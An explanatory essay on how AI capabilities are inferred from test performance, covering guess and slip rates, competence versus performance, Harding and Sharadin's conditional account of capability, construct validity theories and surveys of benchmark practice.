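# Inferring AI capabilities from task performance

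## Capability claims and the tests behind them

People who build, buy, study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) want to know what a given model can do. They usually give the model tasks, score its replies, and draw a conclusion that covers more than the tasks they tested. Such a conclusion is a capability claim, a statement that a named model can or cannot do a certain kind of thing. "This model can add integers" is one of the simplest capability claims, because every sum has one right answer that anyone can check with a calculator.

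In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and four colleagues at Google (2026) tested how well seven large language models add. They drew 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from one digit to a hundred and sent each pair to every model with the words "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, dated from 2025. For all but one model, accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable share of mistakes at twenty digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run computer code. It usually wrote a short script to do the addition, and it went wrong only when it skipped the script or miscopied the result.

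One could fairly say that these models can add short integers, that one of them can add integers if it is allowed to run code, or that most of them cannot add integers reliably. These claims don't contradict each other because they describe different capabilities.

### Capability, task, score and claim

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, break evaluations into their elements, and four distinctions matter here. A capability is something a model can do across a range of cases, whether or not it does it on a given occasion (philosophers differ on what that amounts to in a machine). A task is a particular problem with set inputs and permitted outputs, such as 10,000 sums in one wording. A score is the number that a scoring rule produces from the replies. A claim is the sentence people take from the evaluation, with a named model as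 its subject.

A capability claim can go wrong because of how the test was scored or because the claim doesn't specify which system was tested. Bie and colleagues scored sums by removing commas from the reply, picking the run of digits closest to the correct sum, and requiring an exact match. Under that rule, a reply that gives the right number but then settles on a wrong one counts as correct, while a reply that writes the right number with a space in it counts as an error. Carro and colleagues want evaluators to specify the model's version, settings, tools and computing budget, because "Gemini 2.5 Pro" and "Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution" are different subjects, and only the latter did well on long sums.

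The hard step is going from task to capability, because a finite set of results has to support a claim about an unlimited range of cases. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, borrow an argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their record fits addition, but it fits equally well a rule called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. No finite run of correct sums settles which rule they follow. The models that Barman and colleagues examined behaved somewhat similarly. They were nearly perfect on sums of the lengths they had met in training, but their performance collapsed on longer ones. Six kinds of remedy from the literature delayed the collapse to longer sums, some by a good margin, but none removed it.

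### Benchmarks, agents and the conditions of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The ability it is meant to measure, such as reasoning, is its construct, and its construct validity is how well the score supports conclusions about that ability. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) argues that many benchmarks have weak construct validity because nobody has shown that success on them requires the ability they are meant to measure. Models with high scores on established tests, such as 95.3% on the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag, had trouble with the paper's tasks in invented languages.

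Benchmark questions often take a single reply, but an agent task takes many steps. To find the fault in a program, for example, the model has to run commands, read the output and try again. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs software, called a scaffold, that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this software the harness and define an agent as the model plus the harness, so a score on an agent task measures the two together. NAAIMES (2026), a guide to good practice in testing, lists scaffold design among the extra questions of method that agent tests raise, along with the agent's reliability and the set-up of the isolated computer it works in.

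Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. A token budget limits how much text, including its own reasoning, a model may process before the test stops. Whether the budget matters depends on the task. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), Qwen models gave an answer in 398 of 450 runs on mathematics problems and in all 450 runs on the ARC benchmark under the same budget. They still answered in every ARC run when the budget was cut from 8,192 tokens to 2,048. On the mathematics problems, five recorded failures of DeepSeek models disappeared with a larger budget.

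Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computation or further training. Rewording the prompt may not help much. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts and found none that gave significantly better sums. Letting the model reason for longer can improve results greatly. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports GPT-5's accuracy at maximal and minimal reasoning effort, with answers checked to fifteen significant digits. At maximal effort, GPT-5 got 98.4% of additions and 97.8% of multiplications right, compared with 76.6% and 14.2% at minimal effort. A tester who ran only the minimal setting would have had seemingly good evidence that GPT-5 cannot multiply.

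### Two errors and their rates

Taking a failure as proof that an ability is missing is one of the two errors a tester can make when inferring capabilities from performance. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) states that the inference from failure holds only if there is no equally good explanation on which the system still has the capability.

The opposite error is to credit a model with an ability because it succeeded at a task, when it used a different method. People add from right to left, carrying as they go, but a language model writes the leftmost digit first, before it has worked out any carries. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that models predict the carry by looking only one column ahead. In 147 + 291, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 13, so there is a carry and the first digit is 4. This method is unreliable when the next column adds up to 9, as in 147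 + 255, because the carry then depends on a column further along. Simple counting shows that a model using only this method, and assuming no carry in the uncertain cases, would still get about 91% of random three-digit sums right.

Two numbers describe how prone a task is to these errors. The guess rate is the chance that a model without the capability passes, by luck or by other means. The slip rate is the chance that a model with the capability fails. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, take both from educational testing, where slips include mistakes by a pupil who knows the method but loses concentration.

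Guess rates can be high simply because a question has few possible answers. With two possible answers, the guess rate is 0.5 even without a shortcut. Most of the 29 models in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tended to give the same answer, Yes or No, regardless of the question. Only nine passed a threshold meant to separate models that followed the argument from those that defaulted to one answer.

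Slips are harder to interpret. Many of the mistakes that Bie and colleagues collected were carry errors in borderline columns, where the digits add up to 9 or 10, and these errors looked independent of one another. If each such column goes wrong with probability *p*, a sum with *n* of them comes out right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.02 and a sum has thirty borderline columns, that probability is 55%. This score is consistent with describing the model as able to add but prone to occasional slips, or as unable to add long numbers.

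### What a single result is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the value of a result once someone has put figures on the two rates. Suppose an observer starts undecided, with a probability of 0.5 that the model has the capability, and the task has a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2. A capable model passes with probability 0.9 and an incapable one with probability 0.2. After a pass, the probability of capability is

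(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82.

After a fail it is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.11.

Both results are informative. They stop being so when one of the rates goes up.

| Result | Slip rate | Guess rate | Probability of capability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Pass | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Fail | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Fail | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.43 |

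A pass multiplies the odds of capability by (1 − slip) / guess, and a fail multiplies them by slip / (1 − guess). The strength of a pass as evidence therefore depends mainly on the guess rate, and the strength of a fail mainly on the slip rate. For a model that looks one column ahead, the guess rate on a three-digit sum is about 0.91, so a pass barely changes the odds.

Adding test items quickly strengthens the evidence for a capability if models without it pass each item by independent luck. At the original rates, every pass multiplies the odds by 4.5, so two passes bring an observer who began undecided to a probability of 0.95. More items help much less if the luck has a common source. Suppose one in five models without the capability has a shortcut that works as well as the capability does, and the other four pass an item only once in forty tries. The guess rate on a single item is still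 0.2, so one pass still gives odds of 4.5 to 1. Two passes give just under 5 to 1, and no number of passes can raise the odds above 5 to 1. The extra items screen out models that have neither the capability nor the shortcut, but they can't distinguish the capability from the shortcut because both pass at the same rate. The observer's probability that the model has the capability therefore can't exceed about 0.83.

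The same difficulty limits repeated failures as evidence of incapacity. If the required answer format makes three in ten capable models fail every item, then failing any number of items is at most about 3.3 times as likely for an incapable model as for a capable one.

Some shortcuts are less accurate than the capability they imitate. Looking only one column ahead for carries fails on about one in eleven random three-digit sums, so a model that relied on it would have less than a 1% chance of getting fifty right in a row. Sums with columns that add up to 9 would expose it much sooner. To distinguish a shortcut from the capability, a tester needs items on which they give different answers, and can only write such items deliberately with some idea of what the shortcut might be.

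There is reason to think that errors in AI tests usually share a source. Averaging scores assumes that errors are random and cancel out. Jo and Wilson accept this assumption as more or less reasonable for people but argue that language models violate it systematically, since their results change with the phrasing of a question, the settings and the surrounding text. GPT-5's results on sums support this argument. It was significantly more accurate on numbers whose length is a multiple of three, apparently because its software splits digits into groups of three. A test made up of 30-, 60- and 90-digit numbers would therefore overstate its accuracy, and adding a million more such sums would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

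### Competence and performance

Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the actual use of language. Performance does not always reflect competence, because speakers make false starts and their memory is limited. English speakers stumble over "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", even though it follows rules they use every day, and Chomsky attributed the difficulty to memory, not grammar. Linguists still had to infer competence from performance, as anyone who tests an AI model has to infer its capabilities from its behaviour.

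In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applies the distinction between performance and competence to machines. He begins with infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity. When psychologists showed them objects that floated without support, a test that requires no control of the hands, the infants stared for longer, as though surprised. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak either, but this might be because their vocal tract is wrong for English. So researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. This was much better evidence of a missing ability than the failure to speak, because signing does not depend on the vocal tract.

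For comparisons of people and machines, Firestone draws three rules from experiments on image recognition:

- *Limit machines like humans.* Tiny changes to a picture can make a network take a cat for a dog while people notice nothing. When researchers required the changes to work through a simulated human retina, the altered pictures began to fool people as well, at least at a glance.
- *Limit humans like machines.* Networks label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". People who had to choose from the network's own list of labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
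- *Fit the task to each.* People recognise a cropped image down to a critical size and then fail abruptly, whereas networks seemed to fade gradually. The crops, however, had come from experiments on people. With crops chosen for the networks, they showed the same sharp drop.

One difference between the networks and people remained after all three adjustments. Nine networks were at or near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial.

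The distinction between competence and performance is easy to abuse, since a model's defenders can blame any failure on some unnamed limit on performance. Firestone's cases avoid this problem because researchers identified the obstacle in each one, and in most they removed it and tested again. van Duijn and colleagues give an example for language models: a model that hasn't been trained to answer in a required format may fail a test about other people's beliefs, yet assign the higher probability to the right ending when testers compare the alternatives directly. They also warn against both reading human traits into a machine too readily and dismissing an ability because the machine doesn't exercise it in a human way.

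Which error does more harm depends on who relies on the claim. Researchers use capability claims to track progress and compare methods. Buyers want to know whether a system can take over a job, and an undeserved pass harms them more because they pay for a system that works on the test but not in the office. Regulators and developers use the same kind of evidence to judge whether a model is safe to release. For a developer deciding on safeguards, an undeserved fail is more dangerous, because a model that could break into computer networks but ran out of tokens during the test may go on sale without the protections it needs. The EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several provisions, as Carro and colleagues note. However, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a US standards institute call for comments that closed in March 2026, describes consistent practices as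 "only beginning to emerge".

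## What it means for a model to have a capability

How much a pass or a fail shows about a model's capability depends on what it means to have a capability. On the least demanding view, a capability is just reliable success. On this view, a model that gets sums right nearly every time can add, and there is no further question about whether it really adds.

### Capability as reliable success

Recent papers on training methods often use a definition of this kind. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when a model's average performance over many questions and prompts is significantly above a baseline and holds up under small changes in wording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts an individual question as within a model's capability if the model's chance of solving it on a fixed computing budget exceeds a threshold meant to exclude lucky guesses. The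 choice of threshold can determine whether a model counts as capable. A model with a 55% chance of getting a long sum right counts as able to do such sums if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9.

If having a capability means succeeding reliably, anyone can check a claim about it by running more tests, and people who disagree about whether machines think can still agree on the result. Reliable success is also often all that a user needs. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, rejected this view as a general account of what tests measure, but they described cases in which it is enough. Some tests are samples of the work itself, so good performance on the test is what the tester wants. Or suppose a questionnaire score correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Someone who uses the score only to predict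 sweating doesn't have to say what the questionnaire measures. Similarly, a shop that uses a model to sort customer emails into six folders needs to know how often it picks the right folder, and the shop can estimate that by testing the model on a few hundred of its own emails.

It is difficult to predict behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a counsellor has to forecast behaviour in situations for which nobody has measured a correlation, and so has to rely on a general idea such as anxiety. A company that buys a general-purpose model faces the same problem. Its tasks differ from the test questions, and it can't tell from the success rate on those questions which differences matter.

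Failures are also a problem for the view that capability is just observed success. On that view, GPT-5 gained the ability to multiply when someone raised its reasoning effort. *The Master Key Hypothesis* avoids this result by distinguishing latent capabilities, which a better prompt or a direct adjustment of the model's internal signals can bring out, from absent ones, which would require more training. The distinction is sensible, but it abandons the simple view, because a latent capability concerns what a model would do in conditions other than those of the test.

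### Three requirements

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) try to explain what that further fact is. They first define a model as only the core function that takes in a list of tokens and scores every token that could come next. They treat the prompt, the rule for picking a token from the scores, and any filters or tools as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where a person takes an eye test.

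They admit that this boundary is largely a convention and that an elaborate scaffold may turn the model into a new one. The convention affects some verdicts about what a model can do. If the code tool that let Gemini 2.5 Pro do long sums counts as a background condition, then the model itself can do long sums, because it succeeds under some conditions. If the tool counts as part of a larger system, only that system can do them.

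Harding and Sharadin use the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries, and they set three requirements for any account of capabilities.

The account must require reliability, since Kevin could get a single vase right by luck. A hypothetical model called UNIFORM ignores its input and draws every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text, so if one success were enough, it could do anything that a model can do by writing. How much reliability to require depends on the capability. For hate speech, a developer may worry if the model produces it in any situation.

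The account must also separate competence from performance. Kevin may judge porcelain less accurately in dim light, but he doesn't lose the skill. Likewise, a model's capability should be able to stay the same when changes to its prompts and settings raise or lower its score.

Finally, success must not be a coincidence. Kevin might get every vase right because he has seen them all before, with their labels. Or he might be sorting the vases by wear, in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Both problems occur with language models. GPT-4, for instance, had memorised most of a well-known set of cause-and-effect questions.

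### From the orthodox analysis to a conditional one

Harding and Sharadin think that most machine learning researchers work with what they call the orthodox analysis, on which a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does X. Requiring reliability rules out lucky successes, and a model that fails when badly prompted can still have the capability, because one good set of conditions is enough. But the analysis can't exclude coincidence, since it considers only whether the answers are right, and a model that has memorised the test questions also gives right answers reliably.

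Answers supplied in the prompt cause the same problem as memorised ones. Harding and Sharadin count any procedure that turns a question into an input as a prompting strategy, which includes writing the correct answer in front of each question. Under those background conditions, any model that can copy would be able to do whatever the tester can do.

Harding and Sharadin respond by adding a condition. A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across the test questions when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. Philosophers have used a similar analysis since the early twentieth century, taking "she can swim" to mean roughly "she would swim if she tried". Harding and Sharadin call the explanatory condition "trying" for convenience and don't assume that a model has intentions. Under this definition, a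 copied answer is not evidence that a model can do X, because the best explanation of the answer is that the model was copying.

Harding and Sharadin propose two tests to find out what an output is directed at. The output should change when the tester changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. The tester can change 23 to 24, and can separately replace the plus sign with the word "plus". The table gives the expected replies for the plain question and for two cases in which Harding and Sharadin think that the answer 57 is no evidence of addition.

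| Instruction before the sum | Reply after 23 becomes 24 | Reply after the rewording | Best explanation of the 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 57 | Adding |
| Output 57 whatever the question | 57 | 57 | Repeating a number |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | Any number in the range | Any number in the range | Picking at random |

The instruction to repeat 57 fails the first test because the output should have changed. The instruction to pick at random fails the second, though not always on a single try. With eleven numbers to choose from, a random picker has a 10/11 chance of changing its answer from 57 when it should and a 1/11 chance of keeping it when it should, so it passes both tests about 8% of the time. The tester can check the rival explanations the same way. If the model is just repeating a number, changing the 57 in the instruction to 61 should change the reply to 61.

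Neither test requires a correct answer. This is deliberate, because a model can try to add and fail, and its failures should then count against it. But it also means that a model can pass without trying to add. A model that multiplied the two numbers would pass, because it would reply 782 to the original question and 816 after the change, and the new wording would make no difference. A model that had memorised the original answer could also pass. Given the unfamiliar sum 24 + 34, it would produce some other number, which is all the first test requires, and the only sign of a problem would be that the number is wrong.

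Harding and Sharadin answer that the tester has to find changes on which addition and the suspected alternative give different results. This is good advice, and experimenters had already followed it when they altered benchmark questions to expose shortcuts. But the tester still needs some idea of what the alternative might be. If the alternative never gives a different result, Harding and Sharadin count it as the ability. For example, if Kevin had a rule of thumb that was right about every vase, he could detect forgeries. A model that looks only one column ahead for carries is right on most three-digit sums but not all, so whether it can add them depends on how much reliability the tester requires.

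### Throwing out the non-attempts

To apply these ideas, the tester writes many questions, chooses several sets of background conditions, and decides in advance how to recognise an attempt at the task. The tester then runs the model, discards every output that isn't an attempt, and scores the rest. The model has the capability if its attempts reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions.

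Discarding refusals and recalled answers can change a score a lot. Suppose a model declines to answer 40 of 100 sums and gets 57 of the other 60 right. An ordinary benchmark would give it 57%, but it got 95% of the sums it attempted right. Suppose another model gets 90 out of 100 right, but it recalled 80 of those answers from training and got only 10 of the 20 it had to work out. If the tester can identify the recalled answers and discard them, the model's score drops from 90% to 50%.

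Discarding outputs may make an erratic model look more reliable than it is. Suppose the model with a 55% chance of getting a long sum right makes carry errors independently each time someone rewords the question. It would get the same sum right in both wordings about 30% of the time. Its wrong answers would almost never repeat exactly, so nearly all of them would fail the second test and the tester would discard them as non-attempts. Out of 100 sums, about thirty right answers and fewer than one wrong answer would remain, so the model would look almost perfect. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence gets weaker as the tester rejects more outputs, and that testers should be wary if a model attempts only a narrow range of questions. A score from this protocol is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also publishes the share of outputs discarded.

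Separating attempts from successes is also useful outside the protocol. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, which makes them far less likely to produce hate speech, yet the right prompt can often bring it back. Harding and Sharadin argue that the training changes how often the model tries but has little effect on how well it does when it tries. They also suggest that putting solved examples in a prompt helps a model to attempt the intended task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. A filter that blocks every harmful reply changes neither how often the model tries nor how well it does, so the model keeps its general ability, but the product customers use lacks it.

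One hypothetical case is a problem for Harding and Sharadin's account. If training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech, most people would say that it had lost the ability. Yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They mention a possible fix from the philosophical literature, which is to require that the model have some suitable action practically available to it. They would measure availability by how probable the action is. This requirement gives the right answer here, but it also makes ability a matter of degree, since probabilities shrink gradually and rarely reach zero.

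Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that behavioural tests have limits. Two capabilities might produce the same outputs under all conditions, in which case no change to the input will distinguish them. Some people think this is true of understanding language and tracking which words occur together. Some tasks also allow no irrelevant changes to the input. In translation, for example, any change to the source text may require a change in the result. It can also be unclear how much rewording is enough to rule out that the model is answering from memory. More generally, the same behaviour can have several explanations, and testers can't assume about an opaque model what they would assume about another person. Harding and Sharadin therefore expect that some cases will require examining the computation inside the model.

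### Showing that a model cannot do something

Under the protocol, it is easier to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks one. The model has the capability if it succeeds under at least one set of background conditions, so a tester only needs to find one. Showing that the model lacks the capability requires ruling out every set, but a tester can try only some of them, because any way of turning a question into an input counts as a prompting strategy.

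How strongly a failed search counts against a capability depends on which strategies the testers tried. Suppose a capable model would reveal its ability under one in ten of the strategies that testers might think of. Twenty strategies picked at random would all miss it with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so twenty failures are roughly eight times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one. That is fairly strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. But if the ability appears only when the model can reason at length, and all twenty strategies ran on a short token budget, the failures provide almost no evidence. Testers with access to the model could train it briefly on the task instead of searching for prompts. Harding and Sharadin regard quick success after a little training as indirect evidence that the ability was already there. The evidence is indirect because, by their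 convention, the trained model is a different model.

Claims that a model lacks an ability are easier to defend when they are narrower. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular deployment, and some deployments have few conditions to test. A customer service system may offer its users a fixed menu of questions and convert each into a prompt, so a tester could try them all. A model that has only memorised its answers can also count as having an ability in this narrower sense. In a deployment where it is never given a new question, it has the ability its users care about, which is why the simple view works so well for them.

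Another way to narrow a negative claim is to name the obstacles and remove them. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper about models that handle images as well as text, does this for tasks that depend on earlier steps. It defines a model's natural capability as its success rate without help, and its intrinsic capability as its success rate when the tester supplies correct results for the earlier steps. (A third rate, with deliberately wrong results, measures how easily the model is misled.) If a model can't identify the taller of two bars in a chart even when given both heights, misreading the heights doesn't explain that failure. Other obstacles may remain, but the tester can say which ones have been ruled out.

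### Three accounts of what makes a test valid

Harding and Sharadin assume that the tester has a suitable way of turning the capability into questions. This is easy for adding two-digit integers, because every pair of numbers is a question and its sum is the answer, but nobody can draw up such a list for reasoning. Psychologists have had the same difficulty with intelligence and personality, and they have developed three main accounts of what makes a test a valid measure of a construct.

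The oldest account is Cronbach and Meehl's. They define a construct by stating the laws in which it occurs, and they call the whole system of laws a nomological network. The laws may be statistical, and at least some must involve things people can observe. In an invented example, they return to the score that predicts sweating palms, which someone claims measures proneness to anxiety. The claim gains support if the score also correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense a person is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. If the score has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, it probably isn't measuring academic ambition. When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the network may be wrong, or the experiment may have been poor. Researchers have to judge which is most likely, and if they change the network, they have redefined the construct and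 need new data.

Messick and Kane shifted the focus of validity from the test itself to how people use it. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick treats validity as a property of what people take a score to mean and what they do because of it. He says that meaning can go wrong when a test leaves out part of the construct or picks up things unrelated to it. Stray clues make a test irrelevantly easy for some people, which raises the guess rate, in the terms used earlier. Difficult prose makes a history exam irrelevantly hard for poor readers, which raises the slip rate. But the difficult prose is relevant if the purpose is to predict success in a job that involves a lot of reading. Kane turned this view into a procedure in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The tester sets out the argument that leads from the responses to the proposed interpretation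 and use, including its assumptions, and then evaluates whether the argument is complete and each step is plausible.

On the third account, from Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden's *The concept of validity* (2004), a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Correlation isn't enough. Tall people tend to be heavier, but a bathroom scale doesn't measure height, because the needle moves in response to weight. For an intelligence test to be valid, differences in intelligence between people must cause differences in their scores. The account doesn't require intelligence to be a mysterious substance that produces one person's answers.

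### Freiesleben's case for networks

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. He thinks the causal account is too demanding, because it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute instead of just behaving in ways people associate with reasoning. Researchers have found mechanisms inside models for narrow things such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole. A defender of the causal account could conclude that nobody should speak of measuring such capabilities in models, but Freiesleben finds this too restrictive because capability terms are useful for describing and predicting what models do. A defender could instead identify the capability with the behaviour itself.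 But behaviour on one set of tasks doesn't cause behaviour on another, so this leaves only a pattern of associations, which a nomological network already provides.

He argues that Messick and Kane say plenty about how to justify a conclusion but little about what the test measures. He notes that Kane himself relies on nomological networks when the construct is theoretical. With a network, researchers at least have to say what they mean by "reasoning" before they write any questions.

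One practical objection is that psychologists themselves have seldom done this. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few researchers followed Cronbach and Meehl's recommendation, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown. Freiesleben replies that people are hard to test on many constructs at once, whereas running the same model through another benchmark is easy. This is true, but it solves only the problem of collecting data, and someone still has to supply the laws. Freiesleben would at first borrow them from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of how human mental abilities relate to one another, though he accepts that abilities in models may be related differently.

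A stronger realist reply, following Borsboom, is that many different things can fit the same place in a network, especially a sparse one. Suppose that the questions from several reasoning benchmarks leaked into the training data of some models and not others. The leak would make scores on those benchmarks rise and fall together, as the network predicts. Thunder and lightning are just as closely correlated, because the same discharge produces both, but a microphone that records thunder doesn't measure the brightness of lightning. If developers changed their training methods, correlations that held across the old models might vanish, and only someone who knew the cause could have predicted this.

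The realist can also say that Freiesleben confuses whether a test is valid with whether anyone has shown that it is. If nobody has yet found the attribute that a reasoning benchmark measures, the benchmark's validity is unproven. This is common in science and is no reason to change the definition of validity. The attribute can be any property that differs between models and affects their scores, whether or not it resembles human reasoning. Researchers could therefore look for it by altering a model's internal workings and checking whether its scores change.

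Freiesleben concedes part of this. He calls agreement with the network "at least a necessary condition" if there are causes to find, and otherwise a partial justification for talking about models in psychological terms. His proposal seems the most practical of the three accounts for writing better benchmarks, but it doesn't fully answer whether a high score comes from reasoning or from something else. Cronbach and Meehl had gone beyond correlations and recommended watching how people arrive at their answers and checking whether scores respond to an experimental treatment as the theory predicts. Both kinds of study can provide evidence about causes.

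### What would show that a model can reason

To conclude that a model can reason, Harding and Sharadin would want its answers to change when the premises change in a way that affects the conclusion, and to stay the same when only the names change. They would also want the model to succeed reliably on the problems where this holds, in at least one set of conditions. On the simple view, a high and stable score on reasoning problems would be enough.

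In Freiesleben's network, reasoning covers narrower tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism, and each needs its own set of questions. Two independent benchmarks for the same task should agree closely. The reasoning score is a weighted average over the tasks, and across many models it should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If all this holds, a high score shows that a model can reason, in the network's sense of the word. Messick and Kane would ask how the claim will be used. An office that wants a model to fill in tax forms needs evidence linking the score to correctly completed forms, and must also consider the consequences of errors. A realist like Borsboom would want evidence that a property inside the models produces the differences in their scores.

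These standards can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Freiesleben mentions studies suggesting that some language models do extremely well on reasoning tests and very poorly on working memory tests, a combination that the theory borrowed from human psychology does not predict. On the simple view, such a model can reason, whatever its memory results. Harding and Sharadin would agree if its answers passed their tests. Freiesleben would see a conflict between theory and data, and would suspect the benchmarks first and then the theory. The tax office could ignore the conflict if the forms came back correct. The realist would want to know how the model solves the reasoning problems with so little working memory, since a person who did equally well would probably be solving them differently.

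## Surveys of published evaluations

On all but the simplest of these views, researchers need an argument to get from a high score to a claim about reasoning. Several surveys have examined how often published evaluations give one. Others have counted how often researchers test one model, frequently an old one, and then draw a conclusion about AI in general.

### The argument against general benchmarks

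Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argued that no benchmark can represent a general ability such as "language understanding" with a fixed set of test items. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book, which gave the paper its title. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the world, but Grover finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

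They support this with two famous benchmarks. The creators of GLUE, a collection of English language tasks, informally surveyed colleagues, who proposed 30 tasks, and then dropped some for reasons such as licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. The creators of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, took their categories from a database of English words that other researchers had built for a different purpose. About 45% of the pictures in the 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. No theory of language or vision determined what went into either benchmark. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called it a milestone toward general AI.

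Raji and colleagues don't object to benchmarks for narrow jobs such as transcribing speech, where the test closely resembles the work. For broader abilities they recommend other methods, such as analysing errors or removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

The argument works well against GLUE, but it doesn't show that a finite test can never support a broad claim. Every exam samples from a larger subject, and an examiner can learn a lot from a well-chosen sample about how well a student knows the rest. Raji and colleagues complain that nobody chose the tasks systematically, which suggests that a better choice would help, although they deny that adding more tasks would fix the problem.

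Two case studies also can't show how common the problem is. For *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) collected about 100 papers from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, and grouped the criticisms into nine issues, including weak construct validity, poor documentation and commercial pressure. One of their examples is a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but was detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. They found the papers by following citations from well-known critiques, so the collection is a good guide to what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does. An estimate would require examining benchmarks that weren't chosen for their faults.

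### What 445 benchmark papers reported

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) surveys 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. These came from an initial pool of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced the pool to 2,189, GPT-4o mini screened the titles and abstracts to leave 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445.

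The reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about four parts of each paper: the ability it was meant to measure, the task, the scoring rule and the claims. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and an answer earns credit only if it exactly matches the correct one.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability | 78.2% |
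| Chose items only by convenience | 12.3% |
| Chose items partly by convenience | 27.0% |
| Chose items at random, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Compared results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

About half of the definitions that the benchmarks gave were for abilities, such as harmlessness, that have no agreed meaning. Of the benchmarks, 39.3% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever questions are readily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger ones, and models tend to fail at adding long numbers.

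The lack of statistics matters because small differences between models are often due to chance. Suppose one model gets 80% of 500 questions right and another gets 83%. If their errors are unrelated, two equally good models would differ by at least 3 percentage points about 22% of the time. When a paper reports only the two percentages, readers can't tell how easily chance could produce the gap.

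The evidence of validity was sometimes fairly thin, such as a statement that the design better captured what users want. Only 23 papers compared their results with those from a more realistic setting, though the reviewers considered another 119 benchmarks already realistic.

The reviewers judged the claims consistent with the scope of the paper's definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in only 18. This seems to contradict Raji and colleagues, but the reviewers compared the claims with the definition, not with the questions. A paper could define reasoning broadly, test it on a narrow set of puzzles, claim a result about reasoning, and still be judged consistent.

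All these shares are rough, because the reviewers often disagreed. Two of them independently coded each paper in a random sample of 46, and they agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defined the ability it tested. If both had answered yes at random 78% of the time, they would have agreed on about 66% of papers. Agreement on the sampling method was also close to chance. The sample was small, but it is enough to show that the 78.2% figure depends heavily on what a reviewer accepts as a definition.

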